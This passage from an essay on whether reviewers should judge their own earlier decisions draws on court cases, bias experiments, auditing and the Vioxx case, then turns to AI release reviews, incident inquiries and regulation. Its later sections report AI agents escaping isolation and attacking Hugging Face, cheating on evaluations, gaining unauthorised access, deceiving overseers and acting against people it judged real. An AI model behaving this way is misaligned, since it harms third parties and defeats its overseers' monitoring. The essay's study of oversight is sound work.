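| Mistretta | Helped write sentencing guidelines | Apply them or rule on them | Allowed |
| Williams | Approved seeking a man's execution | Rule on his death sentence | Forbidden |
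| Procola | Advised on retroactive quotas and drafted the statute | Rule on the same quotas | Forbidden |
| McGonnell | Presided when parliament adopted a plan | Rule on an exception to it | Forbidden |
| Kleyn | Advised on a general planning bill | Rule on one railway's route | Allowed |
| Sacilor-Lormines | Advised on general mining rules | Rule on orders to one company | Allowed, but one judge's new job caused a breach |

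American and European courts let judges help with general rules and then decide disputes that raise different questions. Both object when a judge personally took part in the decision being challenged. They disagree about whether a judge who approved a general rule may later decide if it is valid. The American Supreme Court rules on the validity of procedural rules it approved itself, while Procola won its case because four Luxembourg judges had done something very similar.

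Spencer could have heard the salmon case even under the European rule, since New York's council had no reason to consider that land grant. Kent's position in the steamboat case was much closer to that of the Luxembourg judges, at least for the acts he had personally examined, because the issue in the lawsuit was whether the legislature could grant the monopoly at all. His position would have been even harder to defend if he had written objections to a bill, the legislature had overridden them by a two-thirds vote, and he had then heard a constitutional challenge on the same grounds. An American court might have let him sit even then, by treating his objections as an earlier opinion about the law.

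None of these rulings required proof that a judge had been biased. Williams did not have to show that Castille had changed the result, and Procola won although its financial loss did not depend on who had judged the case. The courts were deciding how much risk of bias a litigant should have to accept, so their judgments are poor evidence of how often an earlier approval alters a later decision.

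## What experiments and regulators' records show about judging one's own earlier decision

In a Swedish experiment, judges were more likely to convict a defendant when they had ordered the detention themselves than when a colleague had. Rufus King's objection to a council of revision rested on the same kind of prediction, and courts that disqualify judges for prior involvement do not have to prove it. Experiments can test that prediction because the experimenter controls who makes the first decision. Auditors and drug regulators provide evidence from working institutions, but there the effect of an earlier decision is hard to separate from the effects of money and weak legal powers.

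### The Swedish judges

In an experiment published in 2019, Moa Lidén, Minna Gräns and Peter Juslin of Uppsala University gave 64 judges eight criminal scenarios. The judges either decided for themselves whether to detain the defendant before trial or learned what a colleague had decided. They then rated how trustworthy the defendant seemed and how strong the evidence was, both piece by piece and as a whole, and gave a verdict.

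Judges who had detained a defendant themselves convicted more often than judges who knew that a colleague had done so. They also rated both the incriminating evidence and the evidence as a whole as stronger. Overall, the judges found detained defendants less trustworthy, so assigning the trial to a second judge may not completely remove the effect of the detention.

McKinney, in *How to hack a judge’s brain with science*, reports that judges who had refused bail themselves were "almost three times more likely" to convict. If this meant three times the conviction rate, judges could have convicted no more than about a third of the defendants whom a colleague had detained. The figure is more likely a ratio of odds, which researchers often use for yes-or-no verdicts. If the odds triple, a conviction rate of 10 per cent rises to 25 per cent, and a rate of 50 per cent rises to 75 per cent. The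 increase is never more than 27 percentage points.

On that reading, deciding on detention changed the outcome in at most about one verdict in four. In June 1787, Madison calculated how seldom a judge would meet an ambiguous law he had reviewed, but not how often the judge's earlier opinion would then settle the case. An effect of this size would matter a good deal in those cases, though Madison could still have replied that they would be few.

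Some of the gap may reflect which judges are in each group rather than bias. Judges who chose detention thought the case was fairly strong, so that group contains only judges who already leaned towards the prosecution in that case. The group who heard of a colleague's decision also includes judges who might have released the same defendant. Isolating the effect of deciding would require comparing judges who detained a defendant with judges who would have done so if asked, which is hard because asking them is a way of making them decide.

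The judges who convicted more often may also have been right more often, since the difference in conviction rates does not show which group made the mistakes. All the judges worked from written scenarios, with nobody's liberty at stake and no defence lawyer arguing with them.

The researchers tried an easier remedy on 80 law students. Some rated each piece of evidence separately before rating the whole, and the others rated only the whole. Those who rated each piece thought the total evidence weaker, but this made no difference to their verdicts. The researchers concluded that changing the decision-maker was the more promising remedy, but they had tested it on judges rather than students, so the comparison is loose.

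### Prosecutors, police officers and weaker results

The same team, Lidén, Gräns and Juslin, ran a similar experiment with 40 Swedish prosecutors (*From devil's advocate to crime fighter*, 2019), who had either decided on an arrest or learned of a colleague's decision. Before deciding whether to prosecute, they were reasonably balanced and could argue against their own case. After pressing charges, they leaned more towards confirming guilt. Students in a parallel experiment leaned that way at every stage if the suspect was under arrest. The prosecutors' experience may have kept them balanced until they pressed charges.

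In *The Presumption of Guilt in Suspect Interrogations*, Lidén, Gräns and Juslin gave 60 police officers 12 scenarios in which they prepared to question a suspect. Beforehand, the officers either decided whether to apprehend the suspect or learned what another officer or a prosecutor had decided. The experiment tested whether bias could be reduced by having someone else make the first decision or by making the officer's task less mentally demanding. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experimental research, cites this work as evidence that officers tend to be biased against suspects they have arrested themselves.

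Other results are weaker. In one of the Uppsala experiments, an earlier decision to detain made no difference to how people rated a new and ambiguous piece of evidence. In Germany, 143 judges and prosecutors read a case that cast suspicion on the victim's father, followed by witness statements, the last of which either supported or contradicted the suspicion. They rated the witness equally trustworthy and the statement equally reliable in both versions. They thought the witness had been in a worse position to observe when the statement favoured the father, although the circumstances were identical, but the difference between versions explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in these ratings. They had estimated the father's guilt beforehand but had taken no decision about him, so the experiment tests the effect of early suspicion more than the effect of judging one's own earlier decision.

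A judge can also become attached to one side without having ruled on anything, and keeping judges off a council would not prevent this. Rassin (2020), in *Context effect and confirmation bias in criminal fact finding*, gave 105 Dutch judges case files that differed in details with no value as evidence, such as the suspect's facial appearance. The details affected how convinced the judges were of the suspect's guilt, and then how much they preferred further inquiries likely to confirm it.

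Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, used summaries of real cases and found that people who had judged one piece of evidence reacted more strongly to a later, opposing piece than people who had only read the first. Judges, prosecutors and attorneys were no less prone to this than lay participants. The effect could work against stubbornness, because a judge who had just called the prosecution's evidence strong might swing further on hearing an alibi. But the paper also cites a 2016 experiment in which making more interim judgments about guilt left people less likely to abandon their first belief. The two findings suggest that a preliminary ruling can distort a later one by making a judge either more or less ready to change their mind.

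An earlier ruling can also shift a later one even when the judge has no reason to defend it. In an experiment described in *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals’ Decision-Making*, judges estimated damages for a serious injury at an average of $1,249,000. Other judges, who first had to rule on whether the claim met the federal courts' minimum of $75,000, gave an average of $882,000, 29 per cent lower. The low number seems to have lowered their estimates even though the claim was clearly worth far more than $75,000.

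Records of real trials are a poor substitute for these experiments. In American data, detention before trial increases the chance of conviction, but mainly because people in jail are more likely to plead guilty, and a judge's attachment to an earlier ruling plays no part in a plea.

### Escalation of commitment

Psychologists have studied the same tendency outside the courtroom as escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because one has already committed to it. Barry Staw's 1976 paper *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* reports an experiment in which 240 business students played a company's finance executive. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development, and others learned that a different executive had already chosen. Staw then told all of them how the chosen division had performed and asked them to split another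 $20 million between the two.

Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other groups all gave the previously chosen division less than $10 million, including students who saw the same bad results but had not made the choice. Investing more in a weak division can be sensible because it may need the money, but that reason applied equally to the students who had not made the choice.

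Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) combined the results of many later studies in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* and confirmed that people tend to persist more with a failing project when they were responsible for starting it.

David Schoorman's 1988 study comes closer to the council's situation. It examined supervisors' ratings of 354 clerical employees in a large public organisation. Supervisors who had taken part in hiring someone and agreed with the choice later gave that person higher ratings than supervisors who had played no part. Those who had taken part but disagreed gave lower ratings. On average, this bias explained about 6 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

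King and Hamilton worried mostly about judges who had approved a law. Schoorman's overruled supervisors resemble a New York judge whose objections the legislature had overridden, and the study suggests that such a judge might judge the law too harshly. But a supervisor may have had good reasons to doubt an employee who then performed worse, so the lower ratings were not necessarily unfair.

### Auditors who check their own firm's work

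An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. If the auditor's firm also designed the accounting system or valued the company's assets, the auditor is checking the firm's own work. The profession calls this a self-review threat.

In a 1993 experiment, Robert Libby and Ken Trotman found that auditors who had made an initial judgment tended to remember the evidence that supported it, whereas a second auditor reviewing the judgment remembered relatively more of the evidence against it. This is a good argument for having a second reader even when the first is neither dishonest nor proud.

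Auditors also have a separate bias in favour of whoever hires them. In an experiment that Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described in 2002, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. Those who imagined working for the company that had produced the accounts were about 30 per cent more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules. None of the auditors had approved the accounts earlier. A real auditor may have both biases, and paying the same firm for auditing and consulting strengthens both.

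In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling certain services to the listed companies they audit. These services include bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets and running the client's internal audit. The act also requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over the role after five years.

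Researchers then looked for evidence that the forbidden services had done harm, mostly using data from the years when they were still legal. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with companies that did not. Companies that had bought system design or internal auditing from their auditor were no more likely to issue corrections, and those that had bought tax services, which the act still allows, were less likely to. But corrections were more common among companies that paid their auditors more for a mixed category of other services.

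Douglas Prawitt, Nathan Sharp and David Wood (2012) found that companies whose outside auditor had also done their internal auditing had a lower risk of misleading accounts than companies with other arrangements. They suggest that what the auditor learned in one job helped with the other.

These results count against the view that self-review must lead to worse decisions. They do not prove that it is harmless, because companies choose which services to buy from their auditors, and well-run companies may have chosen differently from badly run ones. Corrections also appear in the data only when someone notices an error, and an auditor who is blind to the firm's own mistakes will catch fewer of them. Still, if self-review had caused a very large number of bad audits, some sign of it should have appeared in the services that Congress thought most dangerous.

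### The office that approved Vioxx

The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the closest large example of a body that approves something and later judges whether it should have. Its staff decide whether a medicine may go on sale and, when reports of harm arrive, whether to add a warning, restrict the medicine or seek its withdrawal.

In May 1999 the FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. The next year, a trial of about 8,000 patients found more heart attacks among those taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, which the trial could not rule out because it had no placebo group. The warning information on the drug's label did not include the results until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial with a placebo group found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes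 among patients taking the drug.

In 2004, the FDA's Office of New Drugs both approved medicines and decided what to do about dangers that emerged later. A separate safety office studied reports of harm but could only advise. David Graham, a scientist in the safety office, told a Senate committee that November that the approving staff usually met such concerns with "denial, rejection and heat". He said the group that had approved a drug had an inherent conflict of interest in deciding on action against it. FDA officials at the hearing defended the agency's handling of Vioxx.

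Graham was describing what he had seen inside the FDA, but he was also in a dispute with his superiors, who he said had pressed him to soften his conclusions about Vioxx. The delay had other causes too. The FDA could not yet order a company to change a label, so it had to negotiate the wording with Merck. Reviewers who had no part in the approval would have had to negotiate too, and they might also have found the naproxen explanation plausible for a while.

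The FDA and other agencies asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, to examine the system. Its 2006 report, *The Future of Drug Safety*, found that the office that approved drugs had much more authority than the safety office. It recommended adding a safety specialist to the team reviewing each new drug and giving the two offices joint authority over safety action after approval. The Institute did not want to take those later decisions away from the people who had approved the drug, so its recommendation is closer to Madison's position than to Rutledge's. Involving safety specialists earlier would have exposed them to the same attachment to their own decision, but it would also have improved the first decision and given a second office a say in the later one.

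In 2007 Congress gave the FDA new powers to require companies to study a drug after approval, change its label and restrict its use. In 2009 the two offices agreed that the safety office should have an equal say on important safety questions. Both changes addressed the problems of Vioxx at about the same time, so it would be hard to tell how much each contributed to any later improvement.

A dispute over the diabetes drug Avandia tested the new arrangement in 2010. Staff in the safety office thought the drug caused heart attacks and should come off the market, while others at the agency wanted to keep it available. The head of the FDA's drug centre allowed it to stay on sale under severe restrictions. In 2013, after independent researchers re-examined the main trial and found no clear increase in heart attacks, the FDA lifted most of the restrictions. The separate reviewers had usefully forced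 the disagreement into the open but, judging by the later evidence, they probably overstated the danger. Like officials who approved a drug, people whose job is to find harm can become attached to their earlier judgement.

### What the earlier reviewer knows

The best argument for letting people judge their own earlier decisions is that they understand the matter better than a newcomer. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more likely in the first three years of an auditor's work for a company, and found no sign of a higher risk in long relationships. New auditors may miss things because they don't yet know the business. The pattern could also arise because companies with something to hide change their auditors.

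Specialist knowledge may limit bias. In one experiment, judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers made a preliminary decision and then rated further information. They preferred information that supported their decision, but criminal-law specialists working on a criminal case did so less than lawyers from other fields, who were no less biased than lay people. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compares 45 criminal judges and 60 criminal attorneys with 64 other people. Gruesome descriptions of an injury influenced the judges' and attorneys' decisions less than other people's, although all the groups overestimated the damage when someone had caused it on purpose. This protection is only partial, and the professionals that Wojciechowski and colleagues tested did not have it.

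A replacement may also judge unfairly, because someone who first looks at a decision after it has gone wrong can find the danger more obvious than it was. Engel lists this hindsight bias among the biases that experimenters have found in judges. McKinney describes an experiment in which American judges resisted it. They reached much the same view of a railway company's duty to make repairs whether or not they knew about a recent accident. If both biases are present, the original reviewer will tend to excuse the decision and the replacement to condemn it.

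An institution can use the first reviewer's knowledge by letting that person explain the earlier decision without voting on the new one. If it needs that person's vote, it can try to weaken their attachment to the earlier decision. Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people were less likely to persist with a failing choice if they had set a minimum acceptable result in advance, or if they expected others to judge how they had decided rather than the outcome. OpenAI's practice of writing down the conditions under which an approval might fail resembles setting a minimum result in advance.

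The timing of written reasons matters too. According to Engel, judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were less biased in one experiment, but in another, judges could use reasons written afterwards to justify a biased decision. New York's council wrote its objections to explain a vote. Maegherman (2023), in *Tunnel Vision in Decisions on Guilt*, writes that researchers have tried several remedies for such bias "with mixed success".

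### From defendants and drugs to laws and models

The evidence carries over best where the second decision asks nearly the same question as the first.

| What someone decides first | What the same person decides later | What is new the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to detain a suspect | Whether the suspect is guilty | In the Swedish experiment, perhaps very little |
| How to prepare a company's figures | Whether investors can rely on them | Tests of the same figures |
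| Whether to approve a drug | Whether to restrict or withdraw it | Harm among a much larger number of patients |
| Whether to object to a bill | What the act means or whether it is valid | A particular dispute and the arguments of two lawyers |
| Whether to release an AI model | Whether to restrict or withdraw it | Reports of how people have used it and what went wrong |

A judge on New York's council usually had more distance from the first decision than the Swedish judges did. Months or years could pass, the lawsuit might depend on a clause nobody had discussed, and the judge had been one of several voters. The detention result therefore probably overestimates the effect in an ordinary case about an act that the council had let through without debate. It may be a fair estimate for a judge who wrote that a bill was unconstitutional and then had to rule on the same point. A direct test would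 randomly assign half a group of judges to vet a bill and, some months later, give all of them a lawsuit about it. This would avoid the difficulty in the Swedish comparison, provided that the researchers compared everyone who had vetted the bill with everyone who had not.

Drug approval is the better guide to releasing a model, because the reviewer must judge again whether the same product is safe enough. But an FDA official does not own shares in the company that makes the drug, while a company's own reviewer may well own shares in the company. The auditors were more lenient towards an imagined employer, which suggests that this reviewer would have a reason to defend the release even without having approved it. Replacing the first reviewer with another employee would therefore remove the bias that comes from having approved the release, but not the bias towards the employer.

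Merck had far more invested in Vioxx than the FDA's staff had, yet it withdrew the drug once a trial with a placebo group had clearly shown the danger. Attachment to the earlier decision could more easily affect people's judgment between 2000 and 2004, when they could still explain the heart attacks in another way. Reports about a newly released AI model are likely to be similarly ambiguous. An investigator may know that a criminal used the model, but not whether the criminal would have succeeded without it.

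## Reviewing an AI model before release and judging it afterwards

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that tests how much AI models can do without supervision, to examine what the agents had done. A month earlier, METR had published an assessment of one of the models involved. Unlike a New York judge on the council, METR had no vote in the decision beforehand, which in this case was whether to release the model, but it had already given an opinion on the model and on OpenAI's ability to notice misbehaviour.

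### METR's earlier opinion

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine reports on OpenAI models that METR made in partnership with the company, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. The ninth, published on 26 June 2026, covered GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated Sol as High in its ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, and considered its safeguards sufficient for release.

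For the June assessment, METR (2026) had access to the finished model and to its raw chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. Sol tried to cheat on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, which made the results hard to interpret. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. METR trusted neither figure, but it judged, partly from test scores OpenAI had supplied, that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

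OpenAI's monitoring had caught misbehaviour inside the company that was similar to the cheating, and OpenAI had told METR about it. METR called this "a reassuring sign" that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies.

On 8 July, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and three days later they began attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI later gave METR a main set of 1,196 agent records, about a tenth of them from Sol and the rest from an internal OpenAI model.

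The break-in was directly relevant to METR's reassurance in June about OpenAI's monitoring. But METR and OpenAI had agreed that the inquiry would not cover how well the company's safeguards worked, so METR never had to decide whether that reassurance had been too generous. The exclusion may have had nothing to do with METR's earlier comment, but it left out the one question on which METR had an earlier opinion to defend.

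METR's findings were not lenient. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that people had previously believed one or two agents were responsible; METR counted about 700. METR had also pointed out gaps in its early drafts, and OpenAI responded by inviting the investigators back and supplying more records.

### The terms of an outside inquiry

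METR published a proposal for handling such incidents the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. OpenAI accepted six questions close to those in the proposal and added a seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

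METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the other terms of the investigation. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 agent records. They could not question the internal model, which OpenAI said it had also made inaccessible to its own researchers.

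The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used Sol to analyse them, although Sol had taken part in the attack and was therefore reviewing its own conduct. They found that its summaries often adopted the viewpoint of the agents under examination, and they could not rule out that some summaries were deliberately misleading. Using another developer's model might have avoided part of the problem.

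In line with its policy, METR took no payment, but it did accept free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. METR made no profit from this, though an investigator OpenAI had not invited would have had to pay for that use with other money.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It let METR quote the agents' reasoning directly thirty times, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private report. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes as a result. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI had also promised at the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, which allows readers to judge them.

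METR acknowledged a different source of bias. It depends on "developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate. It said this concern had affected some of its drafting and editing choices, though it stood by its conclusions. Unlike the attachment to a past decision that Rufus King warned about in 1787, concern about future invitations would also have affected an investigator who had never assessed an OpenAI model.

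OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* went further into how the incident happened. According to the report, the security company CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings, and METR's work informed the analysis. METR did not see the report before publication, and confirming it was outside METR's remit.

Anthropic gave METR better terms. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration mistake connected the models to the internet. Anthropic agreed to an eight-week inquiry, which the two sides can extend. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

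The inquiry led Anthropic to find another incident before METR had examined anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents. In August, while assembling records for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident there. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

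The fourth incident occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. The January incident took place in a test, so it does not contradict that statement, but it shows that the absence of known incidents may prove little. METR must now investigate the conduct of a model it helped declare low-risk, which puts it in nearly the same position as a judge interpreting a law he had let through the council.

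When Anthropic planned changes to another risk report, METR (2026) published its original review alongside the updated one, with an appendix on the differences. This practice should help because it lets readers see where an evaluator changed its mind.

### Two inquiries into one test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of a British government department, so its budget doesn't come from AI companies, but it relies on them for access to models. This makes it less independent than its funding would suggest. For example, Anthropic gave it an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 to test as part of what UK AISI calls an "ongoing collaboration".

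In late July 2026, UK AISI discovered that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten runs of one of its own cybersecurity tests. It had run the test 122 times with seven models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. AISI's *Incident Report* found no evidence of real-world harm.

Two organisations therefore had earlier judgements at stake. In June, Anthropic had described the risk from Mythos 5's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) as "very low". AISI had approved a test that gave the model open access to the internet, without monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. Each could blame the other, AISI by pointing to the model's behaviour and Anthropic by pointing to the test.

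In its August report on the test, AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable. Some of its instructions also wrongly suggested to the agent that it could not solve the task by the intended route. AISI said it planned an outside review by METR.

Its second inquiry, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), examined the model. AISI dealt with its own security failings separately, so this report concentrated on the half of the problem where AISI had less to defend. The research was still useful. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, recreated the test in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds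 for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model seems to believe it is in a simulation.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day, 23 October. It examined the nine runs in which Mythos 5 had overstepped and described the conduct as severe dishonesty. A company that wanted to defend its June judgement could have emphasised the faults in AISI's test much more.

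According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two reports agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models tested but disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. Anthropic may have trained them better, or they may have been more aware of being tested. A company that trains and sells models would prefer the first explanation. If only one organisation had investigated, readers might have seen only one explanation and taken it as settled.

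AISI had the records because it had run the test, and Anthropic had the model, so neither needed an invitation from the other, whereas METR needed one from OpenAI. That helps to explain why AISI and Anthropic could publish on the same day and disagree.

AISI also advises before release but has no vote. In September it published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), based on tests run before OpenAI released the model. GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in simulation more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI could not stop the release, but anyone can now compare its warning with OpenAI's decision. If Astra later causes harm of this kind, AISI will have a reason to find that it had been right, like a New York judge whose objections the legislature had overridden.

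### What the new rules ask of outsiders

Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor that is independent of the developer can still have a stake in its own earlier audits. If one firm audits the same company in 2028 and 2029, it may have to admit in the second report that it missed something in the first. Congress requires the lead partner in a financial audit to rotate, but rotation will be harder here because few people know how to audit a frontier developer and each new auditor would have to learn the company from the beginning.

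New York's RAISE Act depends more on what developers report about themselves. From 1 January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). If the person at the company who decides whether an incident is critical also cleared the model for release, calling it critical may mean admitting a mistake. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest developer covered.

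The White House has asked for outside auditors much sooner. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary accord. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards. A company that hires its own auditor can also usually decide not to rehire it. The experiment in which auditors were more lenient towards an imagined client suggests that this matters even when the auditor has no earlier opinion to protect.

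Some members of Congress want the government to review AI models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of them law, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If the same officials approved models and later decided whether to block them, they would have the same two jobs as the FDA's drug reviewers in the Vioxx case. An AI regulator could give a separate safety office an equal say from the start, rather than waiting for a similar failure.

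The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would see far more than a team that visits for six days and would not need the company's permission to come back. But an evaluator who has worked beside a team for two years, and raised no objection to its model, is poorly placed to investigate that model after an accident. The regulator could move evaluators between companies, or assign each investigation to people who had never worked at the company. Most of the draft's measures would not begin for 18 months, which leaves time to write such a rule.

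### Approval as a defence in court

In American law, government approval sometimes protects a company from lawsuits by people its product injures. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a balloon catheter barred the state-law claims of a patient injured when it burst, because Congress had forbidden states to impose different safety requirements on such devices. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court upheld an award to a musician who lost part of an arm after an injection of an approved drug. Congress had written no equivalent rule for prescription drugs, and the manufacturer could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

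The AI proposals look closer to the second case, because none of them would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Approval would therefore probably not end an injured person's claim, though a statute's final wording could change that. A developer would still show the jury its approval as evidence that it had been careful. If approval did bar claims, it would be much like the final approval in Harrison's model council, and a fault that the regulator missed before release could leave the people it later harmed without a remedy.

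California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, without waiting for a federal regulator, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The suit concerns a test, but its reasoning could also apply to a release. To establish what a company should have foreseen, a state would want to know what the company's reviewers, including its lawyers, foresaw.

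A company that defends itself by arguing that it relied on its lawyers' advice generally gives up the confidentiality of that advice. Confidentiality covers legal advice rather than business decisions, so a lawyer who votes on whether to release a model is less protected by it than one who only explains the legal risks. This is a practical reason for a company to keep its lawyers as advisers, apart from any worry about bias.

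The same lawyer would also be a poor choice to defend the release in court. Professional rules generally prevent lawyers from arguing a case at trial if they are likely to be witnesses in it. California lets the client waive this rule with informed written consent, which suggests that the rule exists largely for the client's benefit. A careful company would give the defence to someone who had no part in the release. A less careful one might tell its lawyers to write less down, leaving anyone who later investigated a harmful release with less evidence of why the company had approved it.

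### Madison's calculation with only a few models

In his calculation, Madison assumed that a judge would have reviewed only a few of the laws that came to court. But an AI company sells only a handful of models at a time, and its release panel has normally reviewed all of them.

Suppose a company investigates 40 serious incidents in a year, all involving released models that its panel had cleared. If half of the incidents depend on something the panel considered, such as whether a filter was strong enough, the panel would be judging its own earlier opinion in 20 of them.

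40 × 1.00 × 0.50 = 20 incidents

If the earlier opinion changed one outcome in five, as in the example based on Madison's assumptions, the company would make four mistakes a year, compared with the judge's two in a lifetime.

The best-documented incidents of 2026 do not fit this calculation very well, because the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic's four incidents and the one at AISI all took place during tests. Most of the Hugging Face agents whose records METR examined ran on an internal model, and the January incident at Anthropic involved an early version of Opus 4.6. A release panel investigating those two incidents would not have been reviewing its own decision, but the people who approved the tests would have been reviewing theirs. A company that keeps its release panel out of later inquiries should therefore also keep out the people who authorise its tests.

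### One harmful model under four designs

Imagine a model that manages appointments and records for medical clinics. In March, reviewers test a filter meant to stop it from deleting records without permission. The filter fails in 2 of 400 long sessions. The reviewers accept that risk, and the company releases the model. In October, clinics begin to report missing records. The filter may be failing, or clinic staff may be giving the model permissions they do not understand. The company must decide whether to withdraw the model.

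Assume that the filter is at fault, and that four more clinics lose records each day until the company acts. The original reviewers know the system well and reach an answer in 3 days, but there is a 40 per cent chance that they wrongly blame the clinics. In that case the truth takes another 30 days to emerge. New reviewers need 10 days and have a 15 per cent chance of making the same mistake. The average delays are then:

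Original reviewers: 3 + (0.40 × 30) = 15 days, or 60 clinics

New reviewers: 10 + (0.15 × 30) = 14.5 days, or 58 clinics

The near tie comes from the invented numbers, but the calculation shows that a company would need to know how much new reviewers reduce the chance of a mistake. Because they take 7 days longer, they are worth the wait only if the reduction is more than 7 in 30, or about 23 percentage points. In the Swedish detention experiment, the effect was probably no more than 27 points. New reviewers would therefore justify a week's delay only if bias were close to the strongest level consistent with the experiment. The result changes if the company suspends the model during the inquiry, because a slower answer then means that clinics lose the use of the model instead of their records.

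If reviewers give advice without a vote, the chief executive decides in March and again in October, on the advice of the same people. This is quick and cheap, and it keeps the knowledge gained in the first review. But everyone involved has a reason to defend the March decision, and the chief executive also risks losing sales. Publishing the advice would help, because some of the clinics might have kept better copies of their records if they had known in March about the two failures in 400 sessions.

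Separate objections would work like Madison's August design. The chief executive and the safety reviewers could each take the model off sale, and only a large majority of the board could override them. Both approved the model in March, but only one would have to admit the mistake for it to be withdrawn. If each had a 40 per cent chance of missing the fault, and their errors were unconnected, both would miss it 16 per cent of the time. They would be reading the same test results, so the real figure would lie between 16 and 40 per cent. The drawback is that one or the other would sometimes withdraw a harmless model.

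Under recusal and rotation, the company keeps a pool of reviewers, and those who cleared the model explain their decision in October but do not vote. A company with 12 reviewers that uses a new panel of four for each release will run out after three releases. If all three models rely on the same filter, every reviewer will already have accepted it. The company could exclude only the reviewers who had examined the filter closely, or it could hire more, but the replacements would still work for the company.

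With wholly separate bodies, one outside organisation or regulator would make the March decision and another would run the October inquiry. The investigators would have no approval of their own to defend, and they would have less reason to please the company if somebody else appointed and paid them. They would also be slow. METR published its report on OpenAI four weeks after agreeing the terms, and that inquiry covered only seven questions. At four clinics a day, four weeks would mean 112 clinics unless somebody suspended the model in the meantime.

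| Design | Bias from the March decision | Knowledge lost | Time to an answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice without a vote | High, because the same people advise and decide again | None | About 3 days | Little beyond the reviewers' time |
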